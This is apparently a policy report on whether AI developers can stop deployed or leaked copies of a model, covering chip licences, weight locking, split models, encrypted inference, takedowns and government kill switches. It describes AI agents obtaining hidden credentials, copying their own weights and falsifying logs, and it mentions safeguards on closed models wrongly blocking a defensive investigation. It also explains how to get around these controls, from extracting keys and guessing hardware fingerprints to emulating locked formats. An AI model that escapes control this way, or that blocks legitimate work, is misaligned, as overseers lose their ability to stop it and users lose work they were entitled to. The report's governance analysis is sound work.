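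The developer can also restrict key release to particular machines. If its policy accepts any genuine processor, an attacker could extract an attestation key from a server bought elsewhere and try to pass that server off as a customer's. The attack could then take place at many more than 50 sites. Intel notes that owners can identify the platform certificates they hold, which would let a developer register each approved server and refuse all others. This limits the attack to machines at known sites but doesn't stop the owner of a registered machine.

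A tamper-evident enclosure, such as a sealed case, shows that someone has opened the server. If an inspector checks the seal once a year, an owner could have up to a year to extract the weights before anyone notices. The broken seal then helps identify the culprit, and the fear of discovery may deter some owners. An enclosure that erases the keys and cuts the power as soon as someone opens it could also interrupt the attack.

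Inspections and cameras have the same limitation unless someone can act in time on what they reveal. A developer could refuse to renew the lease when a camera goes dark or an inspector cannot enter. With a 60-minute lease, the approved program would soon clear the weights from memory. This would help against an attack that takes days, but not if the attacker already had the key.

Limits on outgoing data protect mainly against remote intruders. At 10 megabits per second, sending Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take more than 14 days, leaving plenty of time to detect the transfer. An owner does not need the network, because the whole model fits on a single drive. The owner could also run the stolen copy in the same building. A data limit is even less useful if the attacker extracts the decryption key, because the customer already has the encrypted file and the key is typically only 32 bytes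 long.

Customers with much to lose probably have little reason to extract a model, even if they physically could. A bank that did so would risk being sued, losing its licence for later models and perhaps damaging its reputation with regulators, all for a model it can already use. This reasoning is weaker for a company close to bankruptcy, and it does not apply to a foreign intelligence service with an agent on the bank's staff.

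Reducing the number of sites is the most dependable measure because it works against any method of attack. If a developer used 5 sites instead of 50, and guards and registered machines cut the yearly risk of a leak at each site from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak in three years would fall from 78% to 1.5%. Both the 1% and the tenfold cut are assumptions. The developer would also have to turn away most customers who want the model on their own premises.

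## Could the chip or the weight file refuse to run?

Engineers could build AI chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing a licence. But the most detailed public design has not been built, and it would stop the whole chip, whichever model the chip was running. A developer can also alter, divide or encrypt the weights so that a copied file is of little use by itself, but this helps only until someone obtains the complete weights in readable form.

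### A chip that needs a licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks into every AI chip. Each block would control a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as additions or the routing of data. It would do that work only while it had a positive "usage allowance", which it would obtain as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
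2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip's owner passes this number to an authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that number and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and the block stops working when none are left.

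The random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. As with a lease, the chip stops if no new permission arrives.

The allowance, however, counts operations instead of minutes, so the block needs no trusted clock. But an operator can save its allowance for later by keeping the chip powered and idle, so the design limits how much work the chip can do after a refusal without setting a date by which it must stop. If a licence covers 24 hours of work at full speed and the authoriser refuses to issue another, an operator that uses the chip for one hour a day could keep going for 24 days.

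Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of the area of an NVIDIA H100. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and he allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, compared with the H100's 80 billion. He assumes that the blocks' share of the chip's area equals their share of its transistors, and acknowledges that placing so many blocks could complicate the layout.

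Other engineers have developed compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers. Petrie's design combines these circuits, but he reports no simulation of the complete block and no chip that contains it.

### How hard the blocks would be to bypass

Researchers have extracted secret attestation keys from processors, as the previous section described, but Petrie's main design stores only a public key on the chip, so there is no secret key to extract. An attacker would instead have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A focused ion beam can cut and rewire circuits, but Petrie argues that the parts of an advanced chip are too small for the most common versions of the tool. The attacker would also have to edit thousands of blocks separately on each chip.

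Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Kimi K3 runs on eight chips. Unlocking eight would still require a great many edits, but an attacker could afford to ruin dozens of chips while learning to make the edits. A design that prevents covert use of a large cluster might therefore not prevent someone from running one stolen model.

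### Other proposals for controls in hardware

Licensing is one of several hardware controls that researchers have proposed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Besides licences that work offline, it covers chips that could prove their location, report what they have trained or run, or show which other chips they are connected to. It also covers encrypted connections that could limit how many chips work together. The paper presents these as options for governments and developers to have ready, and lists resistance to physical tampering as an unsolved problem.

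Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would let a chip enforce rules that its overseers could change. *The Open-Weight Paradox* includes FlexHEG among measures that would log training runs and cap the computing power available to workloads without attestation. Chips without these controls would still run a published model without a cap, and the paper acknowledges that older hardware is a difficulty.

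### A chip licence does not recognise a model

A chip multiplies numbers in much the same way whichever model they come from. If an authoriser stops renewing a chip's licence because the chip is running a dangerous model, every other program on the chip stops too. The authoriser also has to know which chips are running the model. It has no list of those chips if the weights have been published, so it could be sure of stopping every copy only by refusing licences to all chips that can run the model.

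Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular weights or approved workloads. The chip would need to recognise the weights, for example by calculating a fingerprint of the file. If it refused only files on a banned list, an operator could get around it by changing a single number in the file, which would change the fingerprint. If it ran only approved files, it would be much better at stopping copies, because the altered file would fail the check. But many more people would object, since a university would need permission for every model it trained and every small change it made.

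Chips already in use do not have security blocks. Petrie notes that hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and that new AI chips take even longer to replace old ones. He and his colleagues had earlier proposed a firmware off-switch that would use security hardware chips already have. It would be quicker to introduce, but more exposed to a physical attack on a single weak point. For a chip already sold, the owner would presumably also have to be willing to install the new firmware.

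An operator with readable weights could run them on an older chip, or on one from a manufacturer that has not adopted licensing. It could also use a licensed chip and mislead the authoriser about what it was running. Still, chip licensing could restrict the use of readable copies, which encryption cannot do. If every suitable chip required a licence, running a readable copy would require a licence that another party could withhold.

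That party might not be the developer. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser would be, and mentions national regulators or countries that have signed an international agreement. In that case, a developer could ask for a chip to be stopped, much as Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable 5, but someone else would decide.

### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA, which designs most of these chips, opposes building a kill switch into them. In August 2025, its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that such a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would create a single point of failure. NVIDIA cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a means of access and in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also rejected the comparison with remotely erasing a phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it.

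NVIDIA's worry about attackers is reasonable, even though it also has a commercial reason to assure foreign customers that Washington cannot turn off their chips. Petrie's own list of risks supports the worry. Someone who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie would require several independent parties to approve each use of the key, store backups in different places, and use different keys for different batches of chips. These precautions would make a disaster less likely and less severe, but a hospital whose computers depend on licences would still be exposed to the authoriser's mistakes.

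Supporters have better answers to other parts of the objection. NVIDIA warns of switches that work without the user's knowledge, but in Petrie's published design the owner would normally pass on the licence requests. NVIDIA also points to medical scanners and game consoles, but the proposals mostly concern powerful chips in data centres. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that these made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. They also argue that better hardware controls could reduce the need for broad export controls, which would let manufacturers sell to more countries.

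### What Congress is likely to require

The *Chip Security Act*, the main US bill on chip security, is mostly about smuggling. Introduced in Congress in May 2025, it would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the bill would also have required the Commerce Department to assess other mechanisms, including ones that slow a chip down or act as a kill switch.

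Later drafts moved away from that idea. A House committee approved a revised bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June, one of the bill's sponsors proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

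The Secretary could instead accept periodic inspections, statements from a reliable company that it still has all its chips, or location checks over a network. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the network check. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

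FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, argues that China relies on smuggled American chips because its own are much less powerful. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later claimed NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. It adds that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. But The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that NVIDIA has since decided to require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology. This suggests that tracking is feasible,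 at least when the operator cooperates, but not that a kill switch would be safe.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Chip Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who said that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to include the act in the final package. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it.

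Even if the bill becomes law, its requirements could take years to come into force. Rehman (2026), writing as a layperson who wants faster action, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version allowed one year for the basic mechanisms, up from 180 days in the 2025 bill. More advanced mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years. The June text follows the same timetable. Location checks might help a government find a data centre, but they would not show which model was running there or stop that model from running.

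### Locking the weights to one kind of machine

A developer that cannot change the chip can use hardware locking, which transforms the weights so that they work properly only on a chosen device or type of device. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues from the University of Cambridge, Imperial College London and Google DeepMind tested several ways to do this in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024).

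A method called hard locking starts with a fingerprint, a number that the authorised device can produce repeatedly but other devices should not be able to produce. The developer uses the fingerprint to scramble the weights. When the authorised device loads the model, it measures its fingerprint and uses it to restore the weights. Another device has a different fingerprint, so its attempt to restore the weights produces useless numbers.

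One of the researchers' GPU fingerprints is the number of clock cycles the chip takes to add numbers repeatedly, which was 307,289 on NVIDIA's A100. They write this count as five hexadecimal digits (20 bits), so there are at most 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible fingerprints, and an attacker without the authorised device can try them all.

In an April 2025 poster summarising their results, Clifford and colleagues give the time per guess for ResNet18, a small image-recognition model. The last column of the table multiplies that time by 1,048,576.

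| How the developer scrambles the weights | Time per guess | Time to try every 20-bit fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encryption (AES) | 0.3 seconds | 3.6 days |
| Shuffling the weights | 2.7 seconds | 33 days |
| AES after a step that disguises wrong guesses | 1.3 seconds | 16 days |

The attacker would succeed in eight days on average, and 100 machines could finish the full 16-day search in under four hours. Guessing takes longer for a larger model if the attacker has to load and test it each time. If each guess took 10 minutes, one server could take 20 years to search for Kimi K3's fingerprint.

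But the attacker would rarely need to search, because GPUs of the same type can share a fingerprint. In the Cambridge team's tests, two NVIDIA products built around the same chip gave identical counts. Someone who knows that a developer locked a model to the A100 can rent an A100 and measure its fingerprint, or look it up in the paper.

A stronger fingerprint comes from the pattern of ones and zeros in a chip's memory when the chip powers on. It differs between individual chips and provides more than 256 bits, far too many to guess. But the researchers note that using it requires firmware support that the devices lack.

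They also tested soft locking, which leaves the file readable. They trained models to be accurate when stored in a format that the authorised chip handles efficiently, and inaccurate in formats suited to other chips. In one test, the image model ResNet50 classified 94% of pictures correctly in the authorised form and about 10% in the unauthorised one, which is no better than chance with ten categories. But one version of ResNet18 lost 41 percentage points of accuracy even in its authorised form.

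An attacker can get around a soft lock by having an ordinary chip imitate the authorised format. In a test on the language model OPT, this reduced the model to about 53% of its normal speed. Running at half speed would annoy a commercial competitor, but it would not stop a criminal who needs the model for a single attack. Retraining a locked model cost more, nearly as much as the original training, and did not always restore its performance.

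Hardware locking makes a stolen weight file less useful to a stranger, but it gives the developer no way to stop a customer from running the model. Clifford and colleagues state that none of these methods provides security on its own, and that they did not design them to withstand someone with physical access to the authorised hardware. A paying customer has that access. The lock also doesn't expire, so the customer's machine can keep restoring the weights long after the developer wants it to stop. As with decrypted weights on an ordinary server, an administrator could also copy the restored weights and run them elsewhere.

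### Keeping part of the model at home

Language models process text in a series of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes on a new list. A developer could give the customer only some of these layers and keep the rest on its own server. The customer's machine would send its intermediate numbers to that server and wait for the result. If the developer turned the server off, the customer would be left with an incomplete model.

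This idea has a precedent on phones. In *Confidential Deep Learning*, VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019) considered dividing an image-recognition model between the ordinary part of a device and its TEE. The TEE could give a program only about 7 megabytes of memory, while even a model meant for phones needed 630 megabytes. They suggested, among other options, running the large early layers outside the TEE and the later ones inside it. This protected the model's secrecy but gave its owner no way to shut it down, because both parts stayed on the user's device.

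Dividing a model between two buildings adds a delay. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token needs the layers on the developer's server. If a round trip to that server takes 50 milliseconds, the model can produce at most 20 tokens a second, and a 1,000-token answer includes at least 50 seconds of waiting. The amount of data is less of a problem. Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, passes 4,096 numbers from layer to layer for each token, according to *MOAI* (2026), a paper on encrypted computation. At two bytes each, that is about 8 kilobytes.

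The developer would also have to decide how much of the model to keep. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so a customer who received 31 of them would hold about 97% of the model. The customer could record the numbers it sent to the missing layer and the numbers that came back, then use them to train a replacement. Keeping half the layers would make this much harder, but the developer would then have to do about half the computing for every customer. The numbers sent to the developer may also reveal something about the customer's text, and many customers want a model on their own premises to keep that text private.

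If the customer trains a good enough replacement for the missing layers, or a developer employee leaks them, the customer no longer needs the server. Until then, a split model gives the developer nearly as much control as a hosted service does, and it doesn't depend on a TEE on the customer's machine.

### Computing on weights that stay encrypted

Fully homomorphic encryption allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A customer could run a model without ever seeing its weights, even in memory. The result would also be encrypted, and the key that decrypts it would also decrypt the weights, so the developer could not give the customer that key. The customer would have to send each result to the developer for decryption, and the developer could shut the model down by no longer decrypting the results.

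An operator who opened the server would find only encrypted numbers, so the physical attacks in the previous section would not expose the weights. But running a model this way is slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a system called Themis, which ran a 128-token input through all 32 of the model's layers on one H100. Themis was 4.51 times as fast as an earlier method that took 1,651.9 seconds, so it needed about six minutes.

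A pass through all the layers normally yields one new token. If every token took that long, a 100-token answer would take about 10 hours. At an assumed H100 rental price of $3 an hour, the answer would cost about $30. An unencrypted copy of the same model can produce many tokens a second on that chip.

Researchers are making this faster. *Cachemir* (2026) adapts a standard technique for reusing work from earlier tokens, which should make later tokens faster to compute than the first. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads the work over several GPUs, and on eight of them it sped up an existing encrypted version of Llama 3 8B by a factor of about 5.6 to 6.3. If Themis gained as much, a pass would take about a minute. On eight consumer GPUs, *TurboFHE* took 8.1 seconds to run BERT-Base, a much smaller and older language model.

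These figures probably understate the computation needed to protect weights. Themis encrypts the user's text to hide it from the company running the model, but that company can still read the weights. A developer that wants to hide the weights from a customer has to encrypt the weights instead. Hiding the customer's text from the developer as well generally requires multiplying two encrypted numbers, which is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one. Kimi K3 also has 350 times as many weights as Llama 3 8B, although it does not use all of them for every token.

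A delay of minutes might be acceptable for a small model that answers a few important questions a day, but it is far too long for a chatbot or a programming agent. If the developer's original weights leaked from its own servers, whoever obtained them could run the model at full speed without asking for a decryption.

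## What can be done about unprotected copies?

A developer cannot itself stop an unprotected copy, but others can make the copy harder to obtain and run. Websites can remove files, cloud companies can close accounts, and courts can order an operator to stop running the model. These measures work best against a very large model run openly on rented machines, and worst against a small one on a private computer. How well they work also depends on how the copy got out, because that affects what the developer knows about where it is.

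### Four ways for a copy to get out

A developer that publishes its weights knows where the first copies are, because it put them on its own download page or gave them to hosting companies. It may also see how often people download the file, but it can't see who keeps it or passes it on.

If a business customer or an approved researcher leaks the weights, the developer has a list of suspects. Giving each recipient a slightly different version of the file in advance would help the developer trace a leaked copy to its source, but not find later copies.

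After a theft, a log entry may be the only evidence the developer has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft up to December 2025, so there was no public example by then of a developer trying to recover stolen weights.

An AI system might also copy its own weights to another machine. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) states that AI agents have already obtained and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators. An agent with such access could rent or break into machines the developer has no record of, and it might falsify the logs that would reveal the move. But an agent can act on someone else's computer without having copied its weights there. Its program may still depend on the model on the developer's machines, which the developer can shut off.

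*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. A copy on one identifiable server would presumably belong in the first group, and copies that spread faster than anyone can remove them would belong in the second.

### Meta's attempt to contain LLaMA

The best-known leak was of LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama language models. In February 2023, Meta offered it to researchers whom it approved case by case. In early March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through several torrents, and that someone had submitted a request asking Meta to link to one of them from its research page on GitHub.

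Meta responded by asking websites to take the model down. According to Vice, Meta described a GitHub user's copy in one notice as unauthorised distribution and copyright infringement, and the page went offline. The head of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, warned its users not to upload the weights.

Another notice, dated March 20, had a much wider effect. Anyone on GitHub can make a "fork", their own copy of another user's project. Meta alleged that all or most of one project's forks infringed its rights as much as the original did, so GitHub (2023) applied the notice to the entire network of 403 projects.

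GitHub could remove its own pages but not the torrents, because the people sharing the file held it on their own computers. In June 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta that the full model had appeared online within days, which made it "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

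Meta did not regain control of the leaked file, even though a large website cooperated promptly. But the leak does not show how much a determined developer could achieve, because Meta had wanted many researchers to have the model and later published newer versions itself.

### Takedowns and licences

Clear cases of a developer recalling published weights are hard to find in 2025 and 2026. In the closest recent example, the host removed the model. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face took down a model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, and many were still there in November. The takedown ended downloads from one page, but it is unclear how many copies of that model remain elsewhere.

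The Chinese company Alibaba has published models in its Qwen family since 2023. Since September 2025 it has kept the most capable ones to itself, but it has not tried to recall any it had already published. Jordamøn notes in *The open-source runway* (2026) that Alibaba's original image model is still available and that users continue to share modified and compressed versions of its older models.

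Alibaba would also have difficulty sending a notice like Meta's. Meta had not given the public permission to share LLaMA, but Alibaba released many Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy and share them. A website that hosts one of these models is not infringing Alibaba's copyright, though it may agree to remove the model if Alibaba asks.

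A stricter licence helps only if the developer can identify whoever broke its terms and find a court with authority over them. Against a thief, the developer would have to rely on other laws, such as those on copyright or trade secrets. Copyright may not protect weights, since a computer rather than a person produces them.

Some people distribute models in ways designed to defeat takedowns. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises open models as torrents that "can never be taken down". That claim is too strong, because a torrent stops working when nobody online has the complete file. This could easily happen to an obscure model, but is much less likely for one that thousands of people want to keep.

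### A billion downloads

According to Jordamøn, people had downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face more than a billion times by January 2026, and developers had made 113,000 variations of them. The download count covers the whole Qwen family, including small models, and does not mean that a billion copies exist.

A model may have far fewer working copies than downloads, or it may have more, because a download counter records requests for a file. If a company's automated test fetches the model 50 times a day and deletes it each time, it adds 18,250 downloads in a year and leaves no lasting copy. Another company may download the model once and install it on 500 servers. Copies that people exchange through torrents or on portable drives do not appear in the count.

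A developer also cannot use the download counter to check whether a shutdown worked. If a website removes a model, downloads from that page fall to zero even if every existing copy is still running.

### When a modified copy is still the same model

Many of the copies in use are no longer identical to the file that the developer published. Users can change a model in several ways:

- *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on new examples, which adjusts some or all of its weights.
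- *Compression* often stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from four bits to two would cut Kimi K3 from 1.56 terabytes to about 0.8, probably with some loss of quality.
- *Merging* combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them. A weight of 0.4 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.5. This works best when both models descend from the same original.

A website can recognise an exact copy of a model by its fingerprint, but changes such as fine-tuning or merging it with another model produce a new fingerprint. Comparing the weights is more reliable. After light fine-tuning, most weights will be close to their old values, which is good evidence of where the model came from. Heavy merging makes the origin harder to establish. A new model trained on the old one's answers, a method called distillation, need not contain any of the old weights.

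Whether a model derived from a copy still counts as the same model depends on why someone wants to stop it. A developer defending its property would care most about whether the model was derived from its own. If a government is worried about a dangerous ability, it would care more about whether the derived model has that ability. It could leave alone a compressed copy that has lost the ability, but a distilled model that has acquired it would be as dangerous as the original.

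Some modified copies are more dangerous than the original model. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts models, tested a publicly available version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and found that it kept the original's abilities but refused almost no harmful requests (Prime Intellect, *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, 2026).

Testing every descendant of a model for an ability would take a lot of work. If each test took one server an hour, checking all 113,000 Qwen variations would take 100 servers about 47 days, and users would keep making new ones. A developer that promised to stop "the model and everything derived from it" could not list all the models the promise covered.

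### Who can cut off a running copy

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which someone could intervene, from the chips and buildings that a model needs to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has the technical control to carry out a shutdown and may not be the developer.

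Each owner can act narrowly or broadly. In their examples, an infrastructure owner can disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre, and a network owner can block a single address or the connections among many. The broader the action, the more it disrupts people who have nothing to do with the incident. The table applies this to unprotected copies.

| Who acts | Narrow action | Broad action | How the model could keep running |
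|---|---|---|---|
| A website that hosts files | Remove one file | Remove every version it can recognise | People run the copies they already have |
| A cloud company | Close one customer's account | Refuse to run the model for anyone | The operator buys a server or finds another company |
| A data-centre operator | Disconnect one server | Cut power to the building | The operator starts a copy elsewhere |
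| A network company | Block one address | Disconnect many networks | The operator changes address or works offline |
| A court | Order one person to delete the weights | Order several companies to act | The operator is unknown, abroad or willing to disobey |

Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials would need to find out before issuing an order: where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to verify the result. These questions are fairly easy to answer when a criminal misuses a hosted service. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures and more coordination.

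Finding an unprotected copy is often the hardest part of shutting it down. A cloud company knows who rents its machines but not necessarily which models those customers run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists workload classification among the controls that data centres could adopt. Classification might help to locate a large copy if it could distinguish one model from another.

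Cutting the power is less dependable than it sounds. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do so fast enough if an AI system escaped its operator's control. They arrange the possible responses on a ladder with six rungs:

1. The developer or operator detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud company disconnects the system from the network and revokes its credentials.
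3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data-centre operator shuts down the facility.
5. The government compels network companies to disconnect it.
6. The electricity supplier or the government cuts it off from the grid.

The third rung fails when copies run on infrastructure the developer does not control. The fourth depends on an operator who may be unwilling to cooperate or impossible to reach. Even the sixth can fail. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

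In Colgan and colleagues' main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed weights, turns the model into an agent for cyber operations and runs it in a leased part of a data centre. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, and the developer has no technical means of stopping it. If the companies involved do not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the realistic way to shut the agent down. Getting an order takes time, so this works only if the agent cannot move to other machines before the order arrives.

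A judge could also order a person known to have the weights to delete them, and punish that person for refusing. It would be difficult to prove that they had obeyed, because all of Kimi K3 fits on one drive, which they could hide. A judge can't issue such an order if nobody knows who has the copy.

National borders limit every one of these measures. The British government rejected Lord Clement-Jones's proposal for an AI kill switch partly because blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from building or misusing them, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

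### RAND's options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers a far more extreme case, in which an AI system outside human control has spread around the world and threatens imminent catastrophe. It covers only technical measures that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

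| Option | Reach | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that an electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below | A strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres per detonation | Massive damage to power, communications and computing, with a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Disrupt the systems that direct internet traffic and look up addresses | Much of the internet, if the operators cooperate or the government gains control of them | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and other essential services |
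| Disconnect major internet exchanges and undersea cables | Most traffic, but never all of it | The same disruption, with some regions possibly cut off |
| Release self-copying programs that compete with the AI for computing power | Any machine that the programs can enter and take over | The programs might be impossible to stop afterwards |
| Release another AI system to hunt down and delete the first | Any machine that it can enter | The second system might also escape control |

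Disabling computers with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons would take many detonations. If each one covered 100,000 square kilometres, reaching a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150. The effect on computers is also very uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar shielding.

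An internet shutdown would also be incomplete. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. If all the root servers went down, stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day. An AI system could also skip the lookups by using numerical addresses directly. Disconnecting the largest 10 to 20 internet exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private connections and satellites would remain.

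Vermeer stresses that an internet shutdown would only contain the AI system. Copies already on a computer could keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet. He considers the two software options more likely to work, although they are highly speculative. An AI system kept under tight human control might be too restricted to defeat an uncontrolled one.

He concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also from RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments strengthen the security around model weights. This costs far less than any measure in the table. It would also help against ordinary theft, which no government would shut down the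 internet to stop.

### Is partial suppression worth having?

Even if nobody can stop every copy, reducing their number may prevent a lot of harm. The best argument for trying is that the largest models need scarce, expensive hardware that is hard to hide in large numbers. One server for Kimi K3 draws 14.5 kilowatts and could fit in a back room, but 500 of them would draw 7.25 megawatts before cooling and would need a data centre. Relatively few companies can supply that much computing power, and they have known addresses, keep payment records and answer to governments.

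If commercial companies controlled 95% of the computing power criminals could use to run a certain model, and all of them refused to run it, the criminals would be left with 5% of their former capacity. This would greatly reduce harms that grow with the number of running copies, such as automated fraud or attacks on thousands of companies at once. It would do much less to prevent a harm that needs only one copy, such as detailed help with a biological weapon.

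Suppression can also gain time. If a model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, delaying its wide use by criminals for a few weeks might let companies fix the most serious ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes a related argument that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

The hardware argument becomes weaker as a model ages. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a model are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those able to train it. A compressed Kimi K2 has already run on two desktop computers. If better chips and compression halved the required number of chips every year, a model that needs eight today would need one in three years. The halving is an assumption, but any steady decline would eventually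 allow a private individual to run a given model.

Uncooperative countries are a more immediate problem. Tech Policy Press published an argument for restricting open models that fail a safety review. The article also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread worldwide in minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate American users. A data centre in a country that benefits from the model has little reason to comply with another country's ban.

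The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, may be becoming less permissive about open-weight models. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both governments had signalled plans to restrict them. The US seemed set to put some Chinese technology companies on a trade blacklist, and China was apparently considering export restrictions. These measures are mainly about commercial and national advantage. Neither would oblige the two governments to help each other find a dangerous copy, and limits on new exports would not remove weights that people already have.

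Partial suppression therefore seems worth trying when the model is new and very large and the harm depends on running it at scale. For a small model that millions of people have downloaded, it would probably take a lot of effort and achieve little.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights see some benefit in nobody being able to switch them off. When the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost it within hours. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a permissive licence and promoted it as available across borders to any business to run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both models were presumably in preparation before the order, but the order made it easier to promote models that users can run independently.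 A hospital with GLM-5.2 on its own server can keep using the model even if Z.ai closes or a government orders Z.ai to withdraw it.

Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, safeguards on closed models blocked some of the company's investigation because they misclassified it as an attempted attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

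Some signatories have a commercial interest, such as NVIDIA, which sells chips to people who run these models. But the International Center for Law & Economics similarly argues for keeping a mix of open and proprietary models, so that defensive tools spread widely.

The disadvantage is that criminals get the same independence as hospitals. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

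How much this matters depends on what other models are available. If a model can do little that existing open models cannot, withdrawing it would achieve almost nothing, and its users would lose a tool that no one else can take from them. If it is the first model with a seriously dangerous ability, the developer has a much stronger reason to keep the weights to itself, at least until defenders have had time to prepare. A developer can also publish its smaller models and keep the most capable ones on its own servers. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba now does this, although its reasons appear to be mainly commercial.

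## What evidence would support a promise of shutdown?

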